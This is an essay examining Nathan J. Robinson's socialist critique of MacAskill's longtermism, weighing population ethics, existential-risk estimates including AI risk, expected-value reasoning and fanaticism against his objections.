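# Nathan J. Robinson's critique of What We Owe the Future and longtermism

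## The longtermist argument that Robinson attacks

Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better is one of the most important moral tasks we face today. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill defended it for general readers in *What We Owe the Future*, published in the summer of 2022. Nathan J. Robinson, editor in chief of the American socialist magazine *Current Affairs*, attacked it that September in his essay *Defective Altruism*. He discussed it again in May 2023 with Émile P. Torres, an intellectual historian and prominent critic of longtermism. *Current Affairs* published the transcript as *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*.

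The essay's main target is effective altruism, which is larger than MacAskill's book. The movement tries to work out, with evidence and arithmetic, which ways of helping others do the most good. MacAskill and Toby Ord, both Oxford philosophers, were among its originators. Robinson objects to the movement's advice that young people take lucrative jobs and give the money away, to its lack of interest in mass politics, and to its fear of superintelligent machines. He recommends socialism instead.

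Robinson writes that MacAskill publicly presents longtermism as the idea that future people matter, that there may be a great many of them, and that we should try to improve their lives. Robinson agrees with this but does not consider it new, since people have discussed "intergenerational justice" for decades. He sets out to refute two further claims that he attributes to longtermists: that we have a duty to bring as many descendants as possible into existence, by settling space if necessary, and that we may treat healthcare or the cost of housing as minor matters unless they affect human survival.

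In the Current Affairs interview, Robinson told Torres that a longtermist listening to them would say they had shown what the premises imply without showing what is wrong with accepting those implications. That leaves the question of which premise to reject, and answering it requires stating the premises as longtermists do.

### MacAskill's three premises

The premises are that future people count, that there could be very many of them, and that we can affect how their lives go.

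MacAskill supports the first claim with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, as the wellbeing researcher Michael Plant notes in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future* (2023). A hiker leaves broken glass on a trail, and later a child cuts herself on it. MacAskill says it does not matter whether she comes along next week or in a hundred years, because distance in time is like distance in space. Effective altruists already accepted that distance in space does not matter morally. Peter Singer had argued in the early 1970s that somebody who would ruin a good suit to pull a drowning child from a pond has no good reason to ignore a child dying on another continent. MacAskill claims only that future people matter significantly, not that all generations must count equally. He allows that we may owe more to our families and to the people whose work has benefited us.

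The second premise needs little argument if humanity survives for long, though estimates of the numbers differ enormously.

The third is the hardest to establish. MacAskill assesses a possible change by multiplying its significance (how good or bad the resulting state is on average), its persistence (how long that state lasts) and its contingency (whether it would have come about anyway). His longest historical example is the abolition of slavery, which he thinks might never have happened without the early abolitionists. Plant doubts this, observing that many people in the movements for women's rights and animal rights had the same ideas at around the same time. Even if the abolitionists brought the end of slavery forward by three centuries, which Plant considers a generous guess, that is a short time compared with the million years in the book's subtitle. MacAskill also holds that the present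 is unusual because civilisation is still malleable but may soon become fixed in whatever form we leave it.

MacAskill concludes that the long-term future is a key moral priority. He recommends lowering the chance of premature extinction, strengthening liberal institutions so that moral views can keep improving, and building up longtermism as a field of research. He uses clean energy as his benchmark for a good longtermist project, partly because it also prevents deaths from air pollution today.

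The conclusion does not follow from the three premises alone, as Plant shows with a parallel argument. Philosophers matter, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives go better, but nobody concludes from this that their welfare is a key moral priority. Establishing a priority requires comparing work on the long-term future with other uses of money and effort, and Plant finds no such comparison in the book.

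The first premise is also more disputable than it looks. The child on the trail will exist whatever the hiker does, but whether most people of the far future exist at all depends on what we do. Someone can care about everybody who will ever live and still hold the neutrality intuition, which says that improving people's lives is good but creating additional happy people is neither good nor bad. MacAskill rejects this intuition and, with a small adjustment for moral uncertainty, accepts the total view, on which one population is better than another if the sum of its members' wellbeing is greater. On that view, adding a happy life makes the world better. Robinson is sympathetic to neutrality, and he concedes in his Current Affairs essay that “quite a lot turns on the issue”.

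### Strong longtermism

MacAskill had already attempted the missing comparison in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), a more technical paper written with his Oxford colleague Hilary Greaves. Its thesis is bolder than the book's. Greaves and MacAskill argue that in the most important decisions today, the best options are those with the best effects on the very distant future.

Their exact claim is that every option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and delivers much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future. They take the far future to start a surprisingly long time after the decision, say a hundred years. The decisions they have in mind are how a society or an individual spends money that could go to any cause, and which career an individual chooses.

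“Best” here means best given what the person deciding knows at the time. Greaves and MacAskill measure this by expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. Suppose a raffle ticket gives a one-in-fifty chance of winning a hamper worth £100. Its expected value is £2, so it is a bad buy at £3, even though somebody will win the hamper.

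Greaves and MacAskill then compare an upper bound on the good that money can do in the near future with a lower bound on the good it can do in the far future. Their rough upper bound comes from insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for around $4,000 on average, or 0.025 lives for every $100. For the lower bound, they look for far-future projects whose expected benefit they can defend with cautious assumptions. If the far-future lower bound is many times higher than the near-future upper bound, the thesis holds for that decision. Greaves and MacAskill say that this claim is comparative, so it doesn't imply that the benefits of bednets are small.

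They start from the total view but argue that the result also holds under several rival views about population, risk and priority for the worse off. They admit that the argument may depend on one controversial assumption about how to treat very small probabilities.

Someone can accept the book's thesis and reject the strong one, for instance by placing the long-term future among the world's leading priorities alongside poverty and disease. Robinson defines longtermism as the view that the very far future should concern us much more than people now alive, which is closer to the strong thesis than to MacAskill's definition in the book. Even under the strong thesis, though, a future person counts no more than a living one. The future takes priority because of how many people could live in it.

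### How many people there could be

MacAskill introduces the subject with a figure of 80 trillion future people. It assumes that humanity stays on Earth, that the population holds at about eight billion, and that our species lasts as long as a typical mammal species, roughly a million years. *Homo sapiens* has existed for some 300,000 years, so BusinessLIVE's *How humanity ends (or keeps going)* (2023), a review of the book, gives the remaining span as 700,000 years. That is a little under ten thousand lifetimes of seventy-odd years, which at eight billion people per lifetime gives about 80 trillion. A review on The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, gives a figure of 9.1 trillion future people if the population fell to one billion.

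Nick Bostrom, also a philosopher at Oxford when he wrote on the subject, had reached far larger numbers by estimating how many people could live around other stars. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. If ten billion biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time.

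Bostrom then drops the assumption that people need bodies. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and he assumes that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ or fewer. That gives 10²⁵ simulated minds per star, or 10³⁸ across all the stars in the supercluster. He concludes that humanity forgoes about 10³⁸ human lives for each century it delays settling the supercluster. This is a rate per century, though it is easy to mistake for a total when people quote the number.

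Bostrom estimates how much human life the future could hold in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain at least a billion people, at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length could still be lived there. For the whole accessible universe, he gives a lower bound of 10³⁴ years of biological human life. If minds can run on computers, the bound rises to 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Greaves and MacAskill use Newberry's estimates to fill in some of the range between these figures.

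| Source | Where people live, and in what form | Future lives |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's book | Earth, at today's population, for the span of a typical mammal species | 8 × 10¹³ |
| Bostrom | Earth, at least a billion people for a billion years | 10¹⁶ |
| Greaves and MacAskill | Solar System, biological | 10²⁷ |
| Greaves and MacAskill | Milky Way, biological | 10³⁶ |
| Greaves and MacAskill | Milky Way, digital | 10⁴⁵ |
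| Bostrom | Accessible universe, digital | 10⁵² |

The lower rows assume that humanity can settle other star systems, and the digital rows also assume that a computer could be conscious. Greaves and MacAskill reply to sceptics that there is no known scientific obstacle to either, so it would be overconfident to be almost certain that either is impossible. Robinson thinks we understand the brain too poorly to say that a computer could simulate one. He may be right, but the second premise does not depend on simulated brains, because future people outnumber the living by ten thousand to one even in the first row.

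### Existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom's examples of permanent loss include a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a technologically advanced civilisation that uses its technology in dismal ways and cannot change course.

Bostrom quotes Parfit to explain why such catastrophes differ from other disasters. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He believed the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild and civilisation might then continue for a billion years.

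How far one agrees with Parfit depends heavily on whether one accepts the total view. In *Astronomical Waste* Bostrom also considers the alternative view that we have obligations only to people who exist or will exist anyway. On that view, sudden extinction would take about forty years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003. He considers this loss comparable in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but would not override all other concerns. He adds that if some people now alive had even a small chance of surviving to enjoy a settled universe, the stakes for them could again be astronomical.

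In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of such a catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six. His estimate for artificial intelligence whose aims conflict with ours was one in ten, more than half of the total. He gave one in thirty for pandemics and one in a thousand each for nuclear war and climate change. These are his own judgements, and he warned readers against taking them as precise. Their purpose, in a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, “is to show the right order of magnitude”.

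Four years later, *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk by Ord, returned to the same four risks but gave no new numbers. Ord explained that he had rounded most of the old estimates to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed by that much. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because emissions were heading for the lower half of the range that scientists had considered and the most extreme warming looked less likely. He thought nuclear risk had risen with the war in Ukraine and the approaching end of the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia. He saw many changes in the risks from pandemics and AI, but no clear overall direction. In his view, a race between the largest technology companies had increased the risk from AI, while attention from governments had reduced it.

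Ord's case for protecting humanity in *The Precipice* rests on more than adding up wellbeing. He argues that earlier generations built up and handed on everything we have, and that we would fail them by letting it end with us. He also argues that a civilisation that gambles with its own survival lacks prudence and patience, much as a reckless person does. Finally, he suggests that humans may be the only beings in the universe able to tell right from wrong, which would give their survival a significance beyond their own welfare.

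Bostrom collects similar reasons. He cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees humanity's future as a shared project, made up of the search for knowledge, the arts, the hope of a more just society and people's hopes for their grandchildren, and who thinks we owe that project some loyalty. Bostrom adds that extinction would frustrate many strong preferences of people now alive, and that most of the world's population would probably vote to prevent it after informed discussion. Few of these reasons grow in proportion to the number of future lives. They support guarding against extinction but do not by themselves make that the top priority, and Bostrom accepts that the priority it deserves may vary substantially between moral theories.

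## Robinson's moral objections and the longtermist replies

Robinson agrees with longtermists that we owe something to people who are not yet born, but he disagrees about how much we owe them and whether we have any duty to make sure they are born.

### Intergenerational justice

Robinson told Torres in the Current Affairs interview that the older idea of intergenerational justice is "much more reasonable" than longtermism. A collection of papers on the subject, *Obligations to Future Generations*, came out in 1978, and some years earlier the American philosopher John Rawls had tried to work out how much each generation should save for the next. Rawls thought that each generation must save enough to build and maintain just institutions, but that once those are secure, it has no duty to keep getting richer for its descendants' sake. On this view, we would badly wrong our grandchildren by leaving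 them a ruined climate, but we don't have to make them as rich or as numerous as possible. Robinson doesn't cite Rawls, though this view would suit his argument well.

Robinson thinks that without this familiar concern, only the strange part of longtermism is left. In his Current Affairs essay, he likens the plans for settling space to Manifest Destiny, the nineteenth-century belief that the United States was meant to spread across North America.

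A longtermist can accept that the idea of intergenerational justice came before longtermism and still say that the older tradition missed things, including practical ones. Robinson credits 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation that gives career advice, with warning about pandemics long before Covid-19. People who believed in intergenerational justice could have given the same warning, but longtermists had a particular reason to look for dangers that could end civilisation.

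The other, theoretical omission is that justice between generations can't explain why extinction would be a terrible loss, if it is one. A generation that kept its institutions and climate in good order, had no children and died out would wrong no successors, because there would be none. Longtermists still think its end would be a terrible loss, so they mainly add a claim about extinction and the value of future lives. Robinson is right that the controversy lies there, but that doesn't make the claim wrong.

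### Maximising and "the right amount"

Robinson told Torres that we should never maximise anything and should "always get the right amount of things". He called maximisation "cancer logic", because a cancer makes as much of itself as it can, and he saw the same logic in uncontrolled economic growth. In his earlier essay, he warned that longtermist plans would make humanity "a kind of cancer on the universe".

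This is a good objection to maximising things that are useful only up to a point, as economic output and population plausibly are. Torres takes it further in the interview, saying that on the utilitarian view people are containers for wellbeing, so we can increase the total by filling existing containers or making new ones. Many people will feel that this is backwards, because the maximiser seems to value people for holding wellbeing, when wellbeing matters because it is good for somebody.

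The cancer comparison is a weaker objection to maximising wellbeing itself. A tumour harms the body it grows in, and anyone trying to produce the most wellbeing would have to count that harm.

It is also unclear what "the right amount" means when goods compete. Suppose a city has £10 million to spend on clinics and public housing, and the right amount for each, taken separately, is £8 million. The city can't reach both targets, so someone has to ask whether the next million would do more for patients or for tenants, which is the comparison a maximiser would make. Robinson could answer differently, by saying the city should help whoever is worst off first, or bring both services up to a decent minimum before improving either. These are respectable principles, but each needs its own defence, and "get the right amount" gives no basis for choosing between them.

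The slogan has the opposite problem when there is enough for everyone. If a lifeboat crew can rescue fifteen people with no more danger or effort than ten, they should surely rescue fifteen. A rule that let them stop at ten because ten was enough would be hard to defend, and I doubt Robinson would want it.

Robinson's own essay also seems to conflict with the rule. In it, he says he believes that replacing capitalist institutions is "ultimately the best way to maximize human flourishing". The essay and the interview are consistent only if he objects to something narrower than maximising itself. He might object to raising the total by adding people, or to sacrificing some people to increase it.

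Robinson supports the second point with a deliberately absurd case. He says that a normal person, asked whether to feed a baby to sharks to lower the risk that a hundred other people will die, would say "Are you crazy?", while a utilitarian would start calculating. He also borrows a dilemma from the neuroscientist Erik Hoel. According to this dilemma, effective altruists must either accept conclusions like this one or drop the aim of doing the most good, which would leave them with the banality that we should help others.

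A longtermist can hold that some acts are forbidden whatever their results, and that among permitted acts we should prefer those that do more good. This view is far from banal, because most donors do not choose charities this way. It permits less than pure utilitarianism does, since the size of the future cannot justify a forbidden act.

Bostrom's practical advice is also closer to a "right amount" than Robinson's criticism suggests. He proposes maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. This is still maximising, but it would appeal to someone who wanted the future to be good enough rather than as large as possible.

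### People who exist and people who might

Robinson writes in the essay that he cares more about giving good lives to the humans who do exist than about keeping humanity going forever. The reasoning is that existing people have claims on us and merely possible people don't. If we fail to treat a sick child, somebody is worse off, but nobody is worse off if a couple decides not to have a child. Robinson asked Torres whether, on the utilitarian view, he was murdering every child he didn't have. Most of us think a happy person's never being born is enormously different from that person's sudden death, but Torres replied that on this view there is no intrinsic difference between them, setting aside suffering and the effects on everyone else.

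If Robinson is right, the astronomical population estimates lose most of their moral force, because people who never exist are not victims, even if there could have been 10⁵² of them. The philosopher Kieran Setiya drew this conclusion in a 2022 review of MacAskill's book, writing that "our ethical equations are not swamped by small risks of extinction" (quoted in Steele's *Neutrality and Longtermism*).

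Robinson mentions in a footnote to his essay that MacAskill rejects the neutrality intuition because it leads to a logical paradox. Robinson doesn't explain the paradox or answer it. Hyde (2023) sets out MacAskill's case in more detail in a hostile review, also titled *What We Owe the Future*.

Nearly everybody thinks it wrong to create a person who will be miserable, and MacAskill argues that whatever makes this wrong should also make it good to create a person who will be happy. He says the world seems better to him because his nephews and nieces are in it. He also cites a 2022 psychological study that found people tend to judge it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones.

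Hyde thinks several of these arguments assume what they set out to prove, and objects that a survey of what people believe cannot show what they ought to believe. The example of the nephews and nieces is indeed weak, because we already love them and so are glad they exist. But Hyde dismisses the survey too quickly. Neutrality gets much of its support from seeming obvious, so evidence that many people don't find it obvious counts against it.

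MacAskill also argues from how easily different people might have been born. If a couple had conceived a moment later, a different sperm would probably have fertilized the egg, and they would have had a different child. Any large policy changes when people meet and conceive, so after a century or so it will have changed who exists. People living in a badly damaged climate in 2200 could not complain that we had made them worse off, because under a better policy they would never have been born. Yet the better policy still seems better, and MacAskill infers from this that creating happier people is good.

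This is awkward for anyone who thinks an outcome can be bad only if it is worse for some particular person, but it doesn't refute Robinson. He can say that if ten billion people are going to live in 2200, we should want them to live well, whoever they are. That lets him compare two futures with the same number of people without saying that a future with twenty billion people would be better.

### Broome's argument against neutrality

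MacAskill takes his most rigorous argument from the philosopher John Broome. Consider three outcomes that differ only in the following way:

- None: a couple has no child.
- Poor: they have a child whose life is worth living, but only just.
- Good: they have the same child, with an excellent life.

By the neutrality intuition, Poor is neither better nor worse than None, and Good is neither better nor worse than None. Suppose that "neither better nor worse" means "exactly as good as". Then Poor equals None and None equals Good, so Poor equals Good. But Good is better for the child than Poor and worse for nobody, so they cannot be equal. Something has to go, and MacAskill gives up neutrality. (Hyde describes the child in the second outcome as suffering. The argument is stronger if that life is still worth living, because most defenders of neutrality already think it bad to create a life of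 suffering.)

The weak point is the step from "neither better nor worse" to "exactly as good". Setiya, in *The New Moral Mathematics*, compares the choice to one between being a philosopher and being a poet. Perhaps neither is better, but they aren't exactly equal. If they were, a tiny pay rise for philosophers would make philosophy the better choice, and it doesn't. Philosophers call such options "on a par". Poor and Good can both be on a par with None while Good is better than Poor, so there is no contradiction. Although being on a par is not transitive, "better than" still is (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), so some longtermists are wrong to complain that this view abandons transitivity.

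Broome saw this way out and thought it had a high price. Suppose that Ann exists with a wellbeing of 10, and compare three worlds:

| World | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | does not exist |
| B | 10 | 5 |
| C | 9 | 7 |

Neutrality implies that B is no worse than A, since the only change is that Ben exists. C is better than B, because the same two people have a higher total wellbeing, shared more equally. So C cannot be worse than A, because then B would be worse than A too. But moving from A to C harms Ann, and the only other change is the addition of Ben, which was supposed to be neutral but has cancelled out that harm. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it cancels out bad things that ought to count.

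This is a real drawback, and Robinson would dislike it because he wants existing people to come first. But it doesn't prove that making happy people is good. The total view has drawbacks too, including the repugnant conclusion, and a reader might reasonably prefer greedy neutrality to that. Robinson's intuition survives Broome's argument, but not in the simple form he gives it.

### Whether extinction is a special loss

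Neutrality can also lead to the conclusion that extinction would be good, which Robinson does not want. Many people combine neutrality with the belief that creating miserable lives is bad, a pairing that philosophers call the Asymmetry. A survey that MacAskill commissioned found that around 10 per cent of the world's population have lives below the neutral level. If a future generation of eight billion is similar, 800 million lives will count against its existence and the other 7.2 billion will not count in its favour, so it would be better if that generation never existed.

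In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen draws on his own work arguing that the Asymmetry does not show that a future like ours would be worse than no future. That conclusion assumes that happy lives have a value of exactly zero, but someone could instead regard them as on a par with non-existence. Happy lives can then absorb some of the badness of miserable ones, a feature Broome criticized as "greediness" but which is useful here. As a result, a future like ours may be neither better nor worse than no future at all, which is roughly what Robinson believes.

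Some reasons to care about extinction do not depend on counting lives. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks how we would feel on learning that everyone would die thirty days after our own natural deaths, or that no more children would be born. He thinks that much of what we do, from cancer research to writing novels, would seem pointless, because we tacitly rely on other people to carry it on. If he is right, humanity's survival matters to people who are alive now, and Robinson has a reason to care about it on his own terms. Long Now Boston, a group that encourages long-term thinking, quotes the similar view that we should care about "the continuation of the human story" however many lives it includes.

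None of this restores the longtermist's ranking. According to City Journal, Setiya finds it natural to think that losing 99 per cent of humanity would be almost as bad as losing everyone, the opposite of Parfit's judgement. If the human story matters mostly to the people taking part in it, preventing extinction is one very important aim among several.

### Whether the long term can wait

Robinson's last moral objection is about timing. In another footnote to the essay, he calls ours the "pivotal generation", with urgent problems of its own, and says the next generation can worry about the long term. He told Torres that if we solve today's problems, some longtermists can look at the distant ones a few generations from now. He adds that our relationships give us special duties. He says that as an American he has a particular duty to try to stop his country from committing atrocities, and that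 he may owe his neighbours things he doesn't owe everybody.

This is reasonable. People in 2150 will know far more than we do about the problems of 2300, and will be better placed to deal with them if we leave them functioning societies. Special duties matter too, and MacAskill accepts that we have some. But these duties don't settle the argument, because most of Robinson's own priorities go well beyond them. He wants good housing, clean water, healthcare and education for everyone on Earth, most of whom are neither his neighbours nor his fellow citizens.

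Longtermists reply that some problems cannot be left to later generations. Robinson himself quotes 80,000 Hours making this point: "if we go extinct, that's it." He says that long-term problems are "by definition" not especially pressing now, but this confuses when the benefits come with when the danger comes. Most of the people who would gain from our avoiding a nuclear war in the 2030s may live centuries later, but the war still has to be avoided in the 2030s. If Ord's estimate of a one-in-six existential risk over the next hundred years were right, leaving the problem to our great-grandchildren would mean a one-in-six chance that the catastrophe came first. It is also unlikely that all short-term problems will ever be solved.

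Robinson later denied that extinction would matter much, which is one way to resist this reply. His Current Affairs article *We Should Be Neither 'Anti-Natalist' Nor 'Pro-Natalist'* answers a piece in *The Atlantic* by Elizabeth Bruenig, who had urged the left to join the right in promoting childbearing. Bruenig argued that anyone who wants humanity to continue is already a pronatalist. Robinson replies that we have no obvious obligation to keep humanity going indefinitely. If our species dies out "in the very long run", he does "not think that is a matter of moral concern".

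His critics have tended to quote this without what follows, where he says he does not think that humans should go extinct. He thinks we should look after "the people who happen to show up", most urgently by preventing climate catastrophe and nuclear war. So he is indifferent to whether the species eventually ends, but he wants to prevent disasters that might end it soon.

One blogger who replied to him, and who does not claim to be a strong longtermist, called this indifference nihilistic. The blogger described a hypothetical button that would massively improve the lives of everyone on Earth but guarantee that humanity went extinct in 200 years, perhaps through sterilisation. The blogger would not press it, because extinction would end all human relationships, knowledge and culture. In the blogger's view, this would be bad even if people chose it or nobody suffered, and one can believe this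 without accepting utilitarianism or the total view.

Robinson could refuse to press the button too. Two hundred years is not the very long run, and forced sterilisation would violate the freedom to have children that his article defends. The last generation would also grow old with nobody young enough to look after them, and his principle covers them because they will have shown up. To isolate the disagreement, we have to change the case so that the last people freely decide against having children and machines care for them comfortably until they die. Robinson's principle gives him no objection to that. The blogger still thinks it is a tragedy, and I suspect most readers will agree, though they may find it hard to say who it is a tragedy for.

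### The socialist alternative

Robinson says in the interview that he is a socialist because he is a "lowercase effective altruist", meaning that he wants to help people and to do it well. He argues that if money on Wall Street would do more good elsewhere, taxing it is far more effective than persuading individual bankers to give it away. He faults the movement's manifestos for ignoring labour campaigns such as Fight for 15, which sought a higher US minimum wage, and invites anybody who wants to serve humanity's long-term interests to join the left.

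Robinson also reports the philosopher Brian Berkey's obvious reply. If political change helps people more than charity does, then effective altruists should favour it, and Robinson has corrected how they apply their principles without refuting the principles themselves. Robinson accepts the logic but says that the actual movement shows little interest in mass politics. His own alternative also needs evidence. He points out that nobody can measure one person's contribution to a political movement. This is a fair warning against trusting only what we can measure, but it also makes it hard for him to show that joining a movement would do more good than the work he wants people to give up.

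## Large numbers, small probabilities and the risk from AI

In his Current Affairs essay, Robinson accuses longtermists who fear a machine takeover of using "made-up meaningless probabilities" because they have no persuasive theory of how anyone could build such a machine. He imagines them conceding that there is perhaps only a 2 per cent chance of disaster, then asking whether we want to take that chance. He says we should ask for proof before we panic about monsters under the bed.

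In the 2023 Current Affairs interview, Torres cites Bostrom's estimates, which run as high as 10⁵⁸ future people, to explain why longtermists would put helping a tiny fraction of them ahead of ending poverty today. Torres also says that we are "clueless" about the far future and should work on problems we understand better.

Robinson objects that nobody has evidence for the 2 per cent figure. Philosophers have developed a different objection, that even an accurate probability can be too small to act on, however much is at stake. Robinson offers no argument about tiny probabilities, though he could borrow this one. A 2 per cent risk isn't tiny, and homeowners insure against fires that are much less likely.

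### What a billion dollars buys

Suppose, for illustration, that we could either spend $1 billion to cut the risk of human extinction by one in a million or give the money to malaria charities. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad cites a 2021 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that bednets save a life for about $5,000. The table compares the two options, using MacAskill's figure of 80 trillion future people.

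| Use of $1 billion | Expected lives saved, present people only | Expected lives saved, future people |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria charities | 200,000 | not estimated |
| Cut extinction risk by 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 80 million |
| Cut extinction risk by 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 800 million |
| Cut extinction risk by 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 8 billion |

If the cut in extinction risk is one in a million, malaria charities win by 25 to one when only living people count, but lose by 400 to one when future people count as lives saved. Anyone who holds the neutrality intuition will deny that future people count this way. If the cut is one in 10,000, preventing extinction wins either way, so the dispute about future people doesn't affect the result. When only living people count, the two options are equal at a cut of one in 40,000.

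Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion of well-targeted spending on AI would cut existential risk by at least one in 100,000. At that figure, malaria charities still do more good for the same money if only present people count. The estimate is the product of two guesses, that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1 per cent and that the money would reduce that chance by at least 1 per cent of its value. They call the first guess highly conservative, since experts tend to put the chance between 1 and 10 per cent. With the experts' figures, the spending would cut the risk by between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, and the benefit to present people alone would justify it.

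The table makes extinction prevention look slightly better than it is. A catastrophe in 2090 would come after most people now alive had died of something else, and bednets mainly protect young children, who have more years to lose. On the other hand, malaria charities might not be able to spend another billion dollars as effectively as they spend their current budgets.

### Where the probabilities come from

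Greaves and MacAskill admit that no hard quantitative evidence exists for the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, which is close to what Robinson says. This matters because AI safety is the only one of their three examples that beats bednets on their most cautious estimate of the future, 10¹⁴ lives, and it has the least evidence behind it. On that estimate, they calculate that $100 would save 0.00003 lives if spent on tracking the remaining large asteroids, 0.02 if spent on preparing for pandemics and 100 if spent on AI safety, compared with 0.025 if spent on bednets. Asteroid tracking and pandemic preparation beat bednets only on estimates that allow some chance of a much larger population, such as one spread across the Solar System.

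"The Case for Strong Longtermism" expresses "some sympathy" with the charge that its probabilities are arbitrary. It replies that a sceptic also has to choose numbers, and that the numbers needed to make AI safety work a worse use of money than bednets are unreasonable. One such set is a future of only 10¹⁴ people, a 0.001 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe, and a billion dollars that removes only 0.001 per cent of that chance. Robinson's best target is the last number. A billion dollars spent on safety might achieve nothing, or might even speed up AI development, and surveys of experts on the size of the danger don't show what effect the spending would have.

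Holden Karnofsky, whom Robinson ridicules, made the strongest version of Robinson's complaint. Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell and later moved from working on poverty to working on AI, and Robinson quotes him as an example of how far effective altruists have strayed. Years earlier, Karnofsky had argued that we shouldn't take explicit estimates of expected value literally. We know roughly how much good a typical project does. If someone estimates from a chain of guesses that a new project does a million times more, the guesses are more likely to be wrong than the project is to be that good. We should therefore shrink the estimate, and shrink it more when the claim is bigger or the evidence weaker.

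A commenter on Gregory Lewis's essay *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2022) applies this argument to long shots. Lewis, who works on existential risk, agrees that weak evidence calls for a discount, possibly of several orders of magnitude, but thinks we should then act on the discounted figure. That seems right, and Robinson doesn't do it. If a sceptic divided Ord's one-in-ten estimate for AI by a hundred, the result would still be one in a thousand, the figure that Greaves and MacAskill use.

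Torres's point about cluelessness also has limits. Greaves and MacAskill raise a version of it, imagining medieval longtermists who set out to improve the distant future by spreading Christianity, perhaps violently. Their example should worry anyone who wants to design institutions for the year 3000. The long-term effects of extinction are easier to foresee because it is permanent. We don't need to know what people will want in a million years to know that there won't be any people then if our species dies out this century.

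### Fanaticism

Expected-value reasoning implies that a tiny chance of a vast enough good outweighs any certain, ordinary good. Many people who use this reasoning dislike that consequence, which philosophers call fanaticism.

Bostrom provides the standard example. He first multiplies 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth by a reduction in existential risk of one millionth of one percentage point, or one in 100 million, which gives 100 million lives. He then takes his figure of 10⁵² lives for a future of digital minds, gives it only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, and considers a risk reduction of 10⁻²⁰. He values this at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, but his inputs actually give 10³⁰, ten billion times more. The error doesn't affect his argument, which shows how little the probability matters when the stakes are this large. Bostrom is more careful in his conclusions, saying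 only that "one might" argue that the tiniest reduction in risk beats saving a billion lives, and calling his advice to maximise the chance of an "OK outcome" a rule of thumb at best.

Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the difficulty with a simpler choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but if you take it, the thousand will almost certainly die and no one will be saved. Greaves and MacAskill think it seems at least permissible to save the thousand, and they regard this as one of the most plausible ways their case for strong longtermism could fail.

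Robinson could follow the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton, who propose ignoring probabilities below some threshold. But the size of a probability depends on how we divide up our actions. Lewis estimates that crossing a road once without looking carries a risk of serious injury of about eight in a million. Someone who ignored every risk below one in 100,000 would never look, and over seventy years of daily crossings would have a nearly one in five chance of serious injury.

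Beckstead and Thomas (2023) argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every way of resolving the paradox has a serious drawback. In their story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of winning by a tenth of a per cent, so each looks worthwhile. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

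Anyone who thinks this result is bad can say that one of the trades was a mistake, even though it offered an enormously larger prize for a minute increase in risk. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity, and show that it can make the best choice depend on events in remote parts of the universe that we can't affect. The other option is to say that every trade was an improvement but the last ticket is still no better than the first, which means denying that "better than" is transitive. Beckstead and Thomas call accepting the final ticket recklessness. This also has a drawback, because a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however slight, to any finite good. Tarsney (2023) goes further in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, arguing that we cannot consistently satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism in full.

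The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel refuses to choose. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, he argues that formal decision theory breaks down when values are huge, and that we can then rationally do without it, as people did for most of history. This would suit Robinson, who writes that doing good "doesn't require much complicated philosophy". But the values at stake in nuclear policy are also huge, and Robinson considers nuclear war one of our most urgent problems, so he would need another way to decide how much to spend on preventing it.

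### How small the probabilities are

Many longtermists answer that they aren't relying on tiny probabilities. In *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, Haydn Belfield says the argument from tiny probabilities belongs to Bostrom's early work. He cites Ord's estimate of one in six, and thinks good policies, such as strong arms control, could reduce existential risk by between 1 and 10 per cent. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review* (2022), takes MacAskill to mean something like a 1 per cent chance of affecting the far future. Lewis draws the line for tiny probabilities at one in a million. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and people still think it sensible for pilots to rehearse for a failure.

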